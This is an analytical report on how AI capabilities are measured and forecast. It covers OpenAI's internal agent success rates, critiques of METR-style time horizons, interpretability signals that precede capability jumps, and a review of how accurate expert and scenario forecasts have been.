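Developers' records of their own staff's work provide a different kind of evidence, because somebody actually needed the tasks done. OpenAI published such figures for January to July in its September 2026 report. An AI classifier reviewed sessions in which OpenAI's research staff had used coding agents and judged whether each task had succeeded. The report grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome the classifier could establish, and left out any point on the chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

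Success rates generally rose over those months, but in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, someone had stepped in at least once. METR's agents get no such help. Counting only tasks that need no help gives a lower success rate. Leaving out tasks without a clear outcome probably raises the rate, since those tasks often need judgment.

OpenAI revised its method for the November update and reported tasks that agents completed on their own. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. The rates also varied greatly by type of work. In the table, the figures for technical questions and for building environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and the rest come from OpenAI's summary.

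| Task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

Success rates also varied across broader task categories. From August to October, agents succeeded on 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

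Because success rates differ so much between types of task, a change in what people ask for can look like progress. If half of an agent's tasks were monitoring training runs and half were writing serving code, its overall success rate would be 52%. If monitoring grew to 70% of the tasks, the rate would rise to 63% even if the model stayed the same. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate.

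The computing budget also grew. Agents' running time per researcher increased elevenfold between May and October, and the median researcher's daily use rose from $1,500 to $2,400 at list prices between September and October. Some of the higher success rate may therefore come from agents working longer on each task.

An agent that fails more than half the time can still be worth using. If a task takes a researcher three hours, the agent succeeds 46% of the time, and checking its work takes 15 minutes, the researcher spends an average of 1.9 hours per task, including redoing the failures. That saves more than a third of the time, but the saving disappears if checking takes longer than 1.4 hours. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, so checking time may matter as much as the success rate. Even so, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers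 in an internal poll preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer using a model from 2024.

Google published a similar chart with Gemini 4 Argon, but according to Naam it covers only one period, so it doesn't show a trend. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though it says some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved.

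### Naam's critique of the task-length trend

Naam argues that benchmark charts overstate what agents manage in real work. From these company records, he estimates that the 80% time horizon, the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time, is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He compares these figures with estimates from a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Those estimates are about six hours for Google, 41 times as long, and nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long. The AI Futures Project's original AI 2027 scenario, published in 2025, predicted task lengths more than 100 times as long as those in the company data.

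If both horizons were growing at the same rate, even a 33-fold gap would delay a forecast by only about 18 months, since 33 is about five doublings and METR's November rate was one doubling every 3.6 months. Naam's claim that OpenAI's 80% horizon is growing more slowly than the charts imply therefore matters more to forecasters than the size of the gap.

One reply to Naam is that the two sets of task lengths refer to different people. METR timed skilled professionals who were new to each project, whereas OpenAI's researchers know their own code. Witkin, a critic of METR, quotes a small comparison in which METR's engineers resolved issues in their codebase 5 to 18 times as fast as outsiders. If the same ratio held at OpenAI, the 33-fold gap would shrink to between 1.8-fold and 6.6-fold. Naam accepts that the difference in speed could be as much as tenfold, which would leave gaps of about threefold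 and fourfold. But OpenAI's measure is only the estimated time a human would take, which could vary severalfold with how much that human already knows.

The baseline times are also least informative for tasks as short as these. Witkin quotes METR's finding, from recordings of 50 attempts, that people spent between 25% and 75% of their time on 5-to-15-minute tasks reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Both of Naam's figures lie in the 2-to-30-minute range, where Fithian found that the time a task takes people has little bearing on how hard it is for AI. If this also holds for tasks inside companies, a slight change in success rates could move an 80% horizon from nine minutes to 16, or well beyond. The difference between the two figures is therefore not good evidence that OpenAI is ahead of Google, especially because staff at the two companies set different tasks.

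Benchmark designers try to remove impossible tasks, but real users sometimes ask for the impossible or leave out essential information. If 10% of requests are like this, an agent must complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If 20% are, it must complete all the others. Naam raised his OpenAI estimate to allow for such requests and for faulty tools, and found that the uncertainty did not change his overall conclusions much.

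Classifier mistakes have a similar effect. If the classifier misjudges 10% of successes and 10% of failures, an agent has to succeed 87.5% of the time to get a measured rate of 80%, while a true rate of 50% is still measured as 50%. Both kinds of error therefore tend to distort an 80% horizon more than a 50% horizon.

Finally, users may hand over only the tasks they find hard, or give agents harder work as their trust grows. Either habit would make agents look worse than they are, and the second would also hide some of their improvement. Users may also stop delegating work at which agents keep failing, which would make agents look better than they are. OpenAI's warning about the mix of tasks doesn't show which effect is larger.

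### Slow growth at 80%, faster growth at 50%

OpenAI's November figures allow a rough check of Naam's claim about growth. Take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths of the two groups of tasks, and draw METR's kind of logistic curve through the two success rates for each month:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
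| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The 80% horizon barely grew, as Naam argues, but the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months but faster than its long-run figure of seven months. On these figures, agents at OpenAI became much more likely to complete long tasks, but the length of task they could complete reliably barely increased.

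The 80% row is very uncertain because it extends the curve far below the two-hour tasks we have data for. If the October rate for longer tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, while the 50% horizon would rise by only six minutes. Naam's estimate is better supported than this one because he worked from OpenAI's charts, which cover more task lengths. His estimate agrees with the 16 minutes in the table partly by luck, since he adjusted his figure for ambiguous tasks.

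METR's benchmark results don't show the same stagnation at 80%. Between GPT-5 and Claude Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon rose nearly tenfold, from 25 minutes to about four hours, and the 50% horizon rose at least sevenfold. However, METR tested the two models on different versions of the benchmark. Messier work may explain the contrast. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, covers 12 frontier models from 2019 to 2025. Witkin points out that none of them succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half of the tasks. But METR also found that models were improving at similar rates on the messier and tidier halves, which suggests that messiness lowers success rates more than it slows improvement.

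Open-ended research is even less like METR's tasks. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing credit to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The original authors reviewed the results and rejected both. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and this kind of work has no agreed length in hours, so it can't be placed on a time-horizon chart.

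### What the next generation's reliability might be

A forecaster can use the time-horizon trend to predict how agents' reliability on a fixed, well-specified task will change. The table shows predictions for a task that agents complete 80% of the time today, assuming that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and that repeated runs are independent. It compares Ord's model with a logistic curve as shallow as the one METR fitted for Claude Opus 4.6.

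| Months ahead | Success, constant hazard | Success, logistic curve | All eight runs succeed, constant hazard | All eight runs succeed, logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 17% | 17% |
| 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% | 39% |
| 12 | 98% | 94% | 84% | 62% |
| 18 | 99% | 97% | 95% | 78% |

Both curves predict that tasks that now need frequent checking will need much less of it within a generation or two. They differ on when an agent will be reliable enough to work without checks. Success reaches 99% after about 16 months under constant hazard and about 28 months on the logistic curve, which is beyond the range of a near-term forecast. If the lag that Rabanser and colleagues found has continued, even the slower forecast may be too optimistic.

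Forecasts for real work have to start from the company data. If the log-odds of success at OpenAI keep rising as they did from March to October, agents will complete 68% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 62% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in April 2027. If the same trends continued to the end of 2027, agents would do better on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which is absurd, so the two trends can't both continue for long. The April figures are also as much a guess about what OpenAI will report as about what its models can do.

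OpenAI could separate the two by keeping a fixed sample of past requests and running each new model on them with the same budget. Changes in what researchers delegate could not then explain a rise in success, but the sample would gradually become too easy, as benchmarks do.

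## Can interpretability tools reveal capabilities before benchmarks do?

Benchmarks and reliability studies measure what a model does, while researchers use interpretability tools to examine the computation behind its answers. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer changes the activations according to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers look for features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to something recognisable, such as a negation or an open quotation mark. They also look for circuits, which are connected parts of the network that together carry out a step of the computation. They can change or remove a feature or circuit to see whether the answer changes.

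Interpretability tools could help forecasters because a skill sometimes forms inside a model before its answers show it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples in language models. In one, components that track the grammar of a sentence appeared before the model's score on a grammar benchmark improved. In the other, circuits for recalling facts formed while the model's learning of facts had stalled, and the model then improved rapidly.

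### A circuit that formed before the answers improved

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the most complete example, a very small model trained on addition modulo 113. The task is to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The researchers trained the model on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon memorised the training pairs but still failed on most of the others. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its test accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

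By taking the finished network apart, Nanda and colleagues worked out how it adds. It turns each number into an angle, like an hour on a clock face, adds the two angles and compares the result with every possible answer c. The comparison has the form

cos(w × (a + b − c)), where w = 2πk / 113

and is largest when c is the right answer. The frequency, k, is how many times the angle goes round the circle as the number rises from 0 to 113. At any one frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one, so the network adds up the results for five frequencies.

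The researchers used the five frequencies to define two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly inside a model while a skill is forming. Both are versions of the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. Restricted loss is the error when the researchers keep only the five frequencies in the model's output, and it measures how well the adding circuit works by itself. Excluded loss is the error on the training pairs when the researchers remove those frequencies, and it measures how well the model could do from memory.

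| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | starts to fall | rises | high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

The circuit was therefore forming for about 8,000 epochs before the test loss dropped. The loss dropped only when training removed the memorised answers competing with the circuit.

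Nobody could have used these measures as a warning at the time, because the researchers learned which five frequencies to track from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot predict when the jump will come. Barez and colleagues find the same weakness in nearly all the evidence for early warning. Researchers identify a sign in a finished model, then look for it in checkpoints, the copies saved earlier in training. Language models also train on far more data than the networks in grokking studies and repeat it far fewer times, and no study has shown that the numerical results from grokking apply to language models.

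### Abilities that ordinary prompts miss

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) found that a model can have an ability that ordinary prompts don't bring out. They trained small image generators on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for a small blue circle, which the models had never seen. In some of the five training runs, the models could draw one after about 8,000 steps, but in others they never managed it.

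The researchers then tried two other ways to get small blue circles from the model. In the first, they added the component that stood for "blue" directly to the model's activations. In the second, which they call overprompting, they exaggerated the colour in the input, for example by raising the blue value from 0.6 to 0.7 and lowering red and green. Both methods worked in every run from about 6,000 training steps. The gap was larger with photographs of faces. The model had been trained on women and hats separately, but ordinary prompts never produced women wearing hats in two million steps. Changing the activations did so from about 500,000 steps.

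An ordinary test can therefore understate what a model can do. For forecasters, however, the experiment with circles supports better elicitation as much as interpretability, because overprompting worked at about the same point in training as the internal change and requires no access to the model's internals. Neither method worked before about 6,000 steps, so neither gave warning of an ability the model did not yet have. Park and colleagues suggest that generative models in general have such hidden capabilities, but most of their evidence comes from simple artificial images.

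### The local learning coefficient

To use a progress measure, researchers must already know which skill they are looking for. The local learning coefficient (LLC) avoids this by measuring how freely a model's weights can change without making its predictions worse. If V is the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε, leaving out a slowly changing factor,

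V ≈ c × ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the LLC. Take a model with a single weight, w. If its loss is w², λ is 1/2, and reducing ε a hundredfold makes the range of acceptable weights ten times narrower. If its loss is w⁴, the valley has a flatter bottom, λ is 1/4, and the range becomes only about three times narrower. A low LLC therefore means that many different settings work equally well, and a rising LLC suggests that the model has come to depend on a more precise arrangement.

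A real model has far too many weights for anyone to calculate this volume directly. Researchers instead sample weights near the current ones and estimate

λ ≈ nβ × (average loss at the sampled weights − loss at the current weights)

where n is the number of training examples and β controls how strongly the sampling favours low losses.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tracked the LLC of a language model with about three million parameters throughout its training, and used plateaus in the curve to divide training into five stages. In the first stage, the model learned which word tends to follow which, and in the second it learned longer common phrases. In the third and fourth, it formed an induction circuit, which lets a model continue a pattern it has already seen, so after "A B C A B" it predicts C. These changes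 were much less visible in the overall test loss.

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) applies the measure to single attention heads, the components that relate words to one another. According to Barez and colleagues, heads with similar functions had similar curves, and the method revealed a previously unknown circuit.

But a change in the LLC does not show which skill is forming. Hoogland and colleagues had to look for behaviour changes that matched each stage, and they found the stage boundaries by smoothing a curve that was already complete. Barez and colleagues report that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened. Scale is another obstacle, since Meta's LLaMA 2 70B, an open model from 2023, has more than 20,000 times as many parameters as Hoogland and colleagues' language model.

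### A successful forecast in small models

At least one study has used models' internals to forecast a capability. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a single-author preprint, Howe (2026) predicted when small language models would acquire the induction skill. Before the skill appears, a model forms a previous-token head, a component that passes on information about the preceding word. Howe's rule raises an alarm when a score for this component reaches a set level.

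Howe trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in their random starting points, and 15 others that could not learn the skill because their training text contained no repetition or they had only one layer. The skill appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps, and the alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier. It never sounded for the other 15 models. An alarm based on training loss ranked the models equally well, but its median warning was only 50 steps, so it was detecting the change as it happened.

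Howe then tested the rule, unchanged, on new models. The skill appeared within the predicted 300-step interval in all ten runs of a wider model, and in nine of ten runs on a different artificial language. In a language designed to defeat the rule, where knowing the previous word was useful for other reasons, the rule wrongly predicted the skill in all ten models that could not learn it. Also requiring an early improvement in the model's copying behaviour eliminated these false positives.

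The amount of warning also depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, made the gap between alarm and skill 2.3 times as long. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a roughly constant point, after about 84% of the time the model needed to acquire the skill. If this held for a large model that acquired a skill on day 60 of training, the alarm would come around day 51. Nine days' warning could be useful to a developer, but an outsider trying to predict a release several months away would not see the alarm.

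The method also depends on knowing a skill's precursor, and nobody has identified one for a skill such as repairing a large program. In public checkpoints from three families of open models, the previous-token head also forms before the skill, but the checkpoints are too far apart to test the timing. In one family, the head was present and the skill absent after a billion tokens (pieces of text), and the next checkpoint Howe used came at 21 billion.

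### Prediction by fine-tuning

A rival method uses fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of a task, instead of examining the model's internals. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) addresses the case where today's models still do no better than chance at a task. As with new and very hard benchmarks, such scores show almost no trend to extrapolate. Fine-tuning makes weaker models start to succeed, and with more examples, even weaker models can.

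Snell and colleagues describe the score as flat until a model's pre-training loss, L, falls below a threshold, E, after which the score rises in a straight line:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the score at chance level and A is how fast the score rises. The threshold depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

E = k × (log D)^α + C

The researchers fine-tune weak models on different amounts of data and fit a curve with parameters k, α and C to the results. They extend the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt. The extended curve predicts the loss at which a future model should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

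They tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They fitted the curve to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four benchmarks, the predicted threshold differed from the true one by no more than their margin of 0.1 in the loss. They then left out the later checkpoints to see how far ahead the method still worked. The last column converts their results into time, assuming for illustration that training compute grows fourfold a year.

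| Benchmark | Task | Extra compute spanned | Time ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | multiple-choice knowledge questions | 4.3 times | 13 months |
| GSM8K | school mathematics problems | 3.9 times | 12 months |
| CoLA | judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times | 7 months |
| CommonsenseQA | everyday reasoning | 1.9 times | 6 months |

These spans are long enough to be useful for the next model generation. But the larger models already existed, so this was a backtest. One of the GSM8K predictions also failed, even though an earlier one had succeeded. The method predicts when models will start to beat chance, not their scores.

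Snell and colleagues made one prediction about a model larger than any they had. The three LLaMA 2 models solved at most 0.16% of APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The method predicted that a LLaMA 2 model would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Snell and colleagues could not check this because the largest LLaMA 2 model had 70 billion.

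The method is also less suited to today's frontier models than to those of 2024. It assumes that pre-training loss is enough to measure a model's ability, but developers now get much of their improvement from reinforcement learning after pre-training. Snell and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on one task may work less well for agents, which must combine many skills. Outsiders can't easily apply the method to closed models, because it requires their training losses and, ideally, a series of checkpoints.

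Testers can sometimes get a similar warning with less effort by using a finer scoring rule. If a model must get all ten parts of an answer right, raising its accuracy on each part from 80% to 95% raises its score from 11% to 60%. A tester who scored each part separately would see much steadier progress. But finer scoring doesn't remove every jump. Snell and colleagues still found one on MMLU and CommonsenseQA when they measured the probability that the model gave to the correct answer.

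### Reading success from a model's activations

A probe is a small statistical model that makes a prediction from another model's activations. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded the activations of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters after the models had read a question but before they began to answer. The researchers then trained probes to predict whether the answer would be correct. Probes trained on trivia questions also worked on other sets of factual questions, and they predicted success better than the models' own statements of confidence.

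Long reasoning makes it harder to predict a model's success from its activations. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tests probes on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, at its high reasoning setting. In predicting whether the majority answer from five attempts would be correct, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64 and a more flexible probe 0.76. AUROC is the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. The flexible probe did worse than the linear one, however, at predicting how often the model would succeed on a question. Long reasoning may make prediction harder because the activations before it contain less information about how it will end.

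Both studies describe existing models. A probe could help researchers decide whether to run an agent on an expensive task, but for a short question it is simpler to let the model answer. A probe also won't transfer unchanged to the next generation of models. Barez and colleagues note that the way activations represent information can change enough, even between checkpoints of the same model, to make an old probe less accurate.

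Crosscoders partly solve this problem by learning a common set of features for several checkpoints. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses them to follow features through the training of Pythia, a family of open models. One feature detects the word ending "-ans", as in "vans". Its relative importance fell from 0.53 to 0.33 to 0.15 over three checkpoints. The paper analyzes models that had already finished training, and it doesn't predict which features a later model will form.

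Internal differences between models can also predict behaviour that a benchmark misses. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examines 270 small models that classify strings of brackets. All scored perfectly on strings like those in their training data, but they followed different rules on unfamiliar strings. Their activations on familiar strings predicted which rule each would follow, which their identical scores could not do. The study tested predictions only about how the same models would behave in new conditions, not about later generations.

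In the work closest to predicting a later model, cited by Barez and colleagues, features linked to character traits predicted whether a model would become misaligned after fine-tuning. The prediction concerned the behaviour of a changed version of the same model, not the abilities of a new one.

Frontier developers also use interpretability tools on their own models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic released in July 2026 with a summary, *A global workspace in language models*, introduces the Jacobian lens, a tool that identifies what a model is ready to put into words at any point in its processing. This includes intermediate steps that the model doesn't write down, such as working out Texas before answering Austin when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The lens can help explain how an existing model reasons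 silently, but it does not forecast how much better the next model will be.

### From a model's internals to a benchmark score

No published study appears to have used interpretability tools to predict a next-generation model's benchmark score before the model existed. Howe made real forecasts, but they were about when small models would learn one simple skill. Snell and colleagues' forecasts span a larger change in compute, but they did not look inside the models.

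Part of the difficulty is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their frontier models private. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the Jacobian lens on an open model, whose weights anyone can download, because outsiders can't run the tool on Claude. Even METR could not freely use Anthropic's unreleased models. Developers could do this research themselves, but they have less need for an indirect sign of capability because they can run the benchmark on a model while it is still in training.

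Even with better access, researchers would still have to predict a benchmark score from an internal feature. Suppose a task requires five independent skills, and an agent has a 90% chance of applying each of the first four correctly. If its chance on the fifth rises from 10% to 90%, its success rate rises from 7% to 59%. A researcher who had seen only the fifth skill forming could not have predicted either success rate. The score also depends on the harness and computing budget, which are not visible in the weights.

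A useful test would use a family of open models whose developer publishes checkpoints. Researchers would measure the internals of one generation, register a forecast of the next generation's score on a named benchmark, and compare the forecast's error with that of a simple trend line. The trend line is hard to beat, since a straight line through earlier ECI scores did well in the backtest.

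## How accurate have expert and AI forecasters been?

Most published forecasts of AI progress are judgments based on trend lines, task lengths and news from the laboratories, not the output of a single formula. Assessing their accuracy requires scoring many of them.

### How to score a forecast

Forecasters usually predict a quantity by giving a range and the chance that it will contain the outcome. Interval coverage is the share of ranges that did contain it. For example, if only three of a forecaster's ten 60% intervals contain the outcome, coverage is 30% and the intervals were probably too narrow. With only ten forecasts, though, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would capture four or fewer outcomes about one time in six. Vague forecasts can also have high coverage, because a range from one minute to one year would contain almost any time horizon.

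For a yes-or-no question, the usual measure is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For example, a 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

A forecaster's Brier score on a question with only one threshold can be good even when the forecast is far off. Someone who expects a horizon of 1,000 hours scores very well on "Will it exceed 40 hours?" if the horizon turns out to be 50 hours. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) therefore also uses the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold and so penalises the forecast for being 950 hours too high.

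### Experts' forecasts of benchmark scores

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks that included shorter-term questions about AI. The participants were subject experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 questions that had resolved across all subjects. Language models scored much higher than participants expected on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of reading long passages). Superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did.

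The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs LEAP, a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, described in *Introducing LEAP*. The panel's median forecast for 2026 was a score of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming-contest problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released before 2026, scored 33% on one of the benchmark's problem sets.

In spring 2026, the panel's median forecasts for the best 80% time horizon at the end of the year were 3 to 3.5 hours. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, at four hours, so the forecasts were already too low more than six months before the end of the year. Much of this error came from the starting point, because the experts expected roughly 2.3-fold growth from a published record of 1.5 hours. The same growth from four hours would have given about nine hours. METR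 has since changed its task set, which could raise or lower Mythos Preview's figure.

Survey wording can also cause errors. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its account of a question that asked respondents to predict what the panel would later say. The answers are forecasts of expert opinion, but readers can easily mistake them for probabilities of the event.

Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified in 2025, by contrast, were too high. The median forecast in AI Digest's survey was seven points above the best score at the end of the year. Forecasters on Metaculus expected 90% by September, but the best score was still nine points below that three months later.

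### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

In January, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a 60% interval of 15 to 40 hours. In February, she wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her new guess was more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure a horizon that long.

Claude Opus 4.6 changed Cotra's mind, though she did not take METR's estimate of 12 hours for it literally. METR had 19 software tasks that it thought would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Agents working from very precise specifications had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. With ten months of progress still to come, she no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year.

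Cotra also thought that horizons might start to grow faster than exponentially, because long projects are easier to divide than short ones. A team can split a month's work into parts, but several people can't usefully debug one failing test together. If agents could divide long projects in the same way, an agent that was consistent on 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any length. She doubted that this would work completely, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

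If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months from GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours in September, the frontier will reach about 85 hours on 31 December, above the January interval and below the February guess. The final score will also depend on whether results from METR's new task set count, since the old set could not reliably measure horizons that long.

Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2026, with no people needed for ideas or implementation. Other forecasters told her this seemed a bit high, but by February she thought it was about right. If it doesn't happen, her forecast will score 0.01, while a forecast of 2% would have scored 0.0004. Both scores are excellent, and a single outcome can't show which probability was more sensible.

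### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's AI 2027 scenario describes progress through the end of 2027 in enough detail to grade. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, calculated a pace for each of its numerical predictions about 2025, where 100% means events kept to the scenario's schedule.

Overall, progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update with data to July 2026 raised this to about 75%. Progress that the scenario predicts in twelve months would take about eighteen months at 65% of the pace and sixteen at 75%.

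The result depends on how the predictions are combined. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58% to 66% by averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and the median individual prediction was at 84%. They prefer to average over categories because this keeps a group of closely related predictions from counting many times. They also judged most of the scenario's non-numerical predictions to be on schedule, but they were grading their own forecasts, and predictions without numbers leave a lot of room for generous grading.

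The scenario's predictions were much less accurate for real work, if Naam is right that it predicted task lengths more than 100 times those in OpenAI's and Google's records. Naam acknowledges that its authors had warned of a possible gap between benchmark tasks and real ones.

Events may be ahead of the AI 2027 scenario on another practical measure, how much AI speeds up research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's investigation at Anthropic that AI has made progress there 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, which would be five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario may underestimate how much today's models speed up research, even if measured capabilities are behind its schedule. METR's estimate could also be too high.

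### The AI Futures Project's forecasts of November 2026

The 1.7-fold speed-up surprised the forecasters. Their model's most aggressive version, from August, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress that much by November. If the speed-up is real, that forecast has a Brier score above 0.92, far worse than answering 50%. According to Zvi, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration either, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

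But METR's project staff would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 times. If AI accounted for 80% of that, its contribution would be about 1.24 times, and Greenblatt's forecast would have been right. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

After METR's report, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. Its main milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest in the group, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November, all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers or governments deliberately slowed progress. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance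 that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

They checked the main forecast in several ways:

| What they extrapolated | Superhuman AI Researcher expected |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Gain in research speed per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
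| Staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| The group's full model, limited to runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

The methods rely heavily on the same recent evidence about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears. If the company's past year was unusual, several of them will be wrong for the same reason. The full model also gives a later date when the forecasters add the assumption that the speed-up was 1.2 times in May.

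In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project. He did so partly because Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much that he cut his estimate of the 80% horizon such a system would need from three years to one. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, before the larger change in November.

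A forecaster who makes full use of the evidence should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Repeated revisions in one direction therefore suggest that each was too small. Three such revisions are weak evidence of this, since three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time.

### Do experts underestimate benchmarks and overestimate practical effects?

People often summarise the record this way. The table lists this section's forecasts that bear on the claim, including some for the end of 2026 that actual results have already surpassed.

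| Forecast | Outcome so far | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|
| **Benchmarks** | | |
| 2022 tournament, MATH | higher than expected | too low |
| 2022 tournament, MMLU | higher than expected | too low |
| 2022 tournament, QuALITY | higher than expected | too low |
| LEAP, LiveCodeBench Pro Hard in 2026: 14% | 33% on one problem set | too low |
| LEAP, 80% horizon at end of 2026: 3–3.5 hours | about 4 hours | too low |
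| Cotra, 50% horizon at end of 2026: 24 hours | about 40 hours | too low |
| AI Digest, SWE-bench Verified at end of 2025: 88% | 80.9% | too high |
| Metaculus, 90% on SWE-bench Verified by September 2025 | not reached in 2025 | too high |
| AI 2027, numerical predictions for 2025 | about 65% of predicted pace | too high |
| **Practical effects** | | |
| AI Futures Project, AI speeds up research 1.7 times by November 2026: under 4% | about 1.7 times, very uncertain | too low |
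| AI 2027, length of tasks agents can do | less than a hundredth as long in real work, according to Naam | too high |

Six of the nine benchmark forecasts were too low. This is weak evidence of a general bias, because nine coin tosses would give at least six heads about 25% of the time.

The timing of the count also makes underestimates more likely to appear in it. A record score can only rise, so a forecast for December can be proved too low as early as May, but it can't be proved too high until the deadline. Excluding the three forecasts for 2026, three benchmark forecasts were too low and three were too high.

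These outcomes are not independent either. The same participants made all three tournament forecasts at about the same time, and two of the forecasts that were too high concern one benchmark in one year. If n outcomes have an average correlation of r, they carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With nine outcomes and a correlation of 0.5, which is only an illustration, the answer is 1.8.

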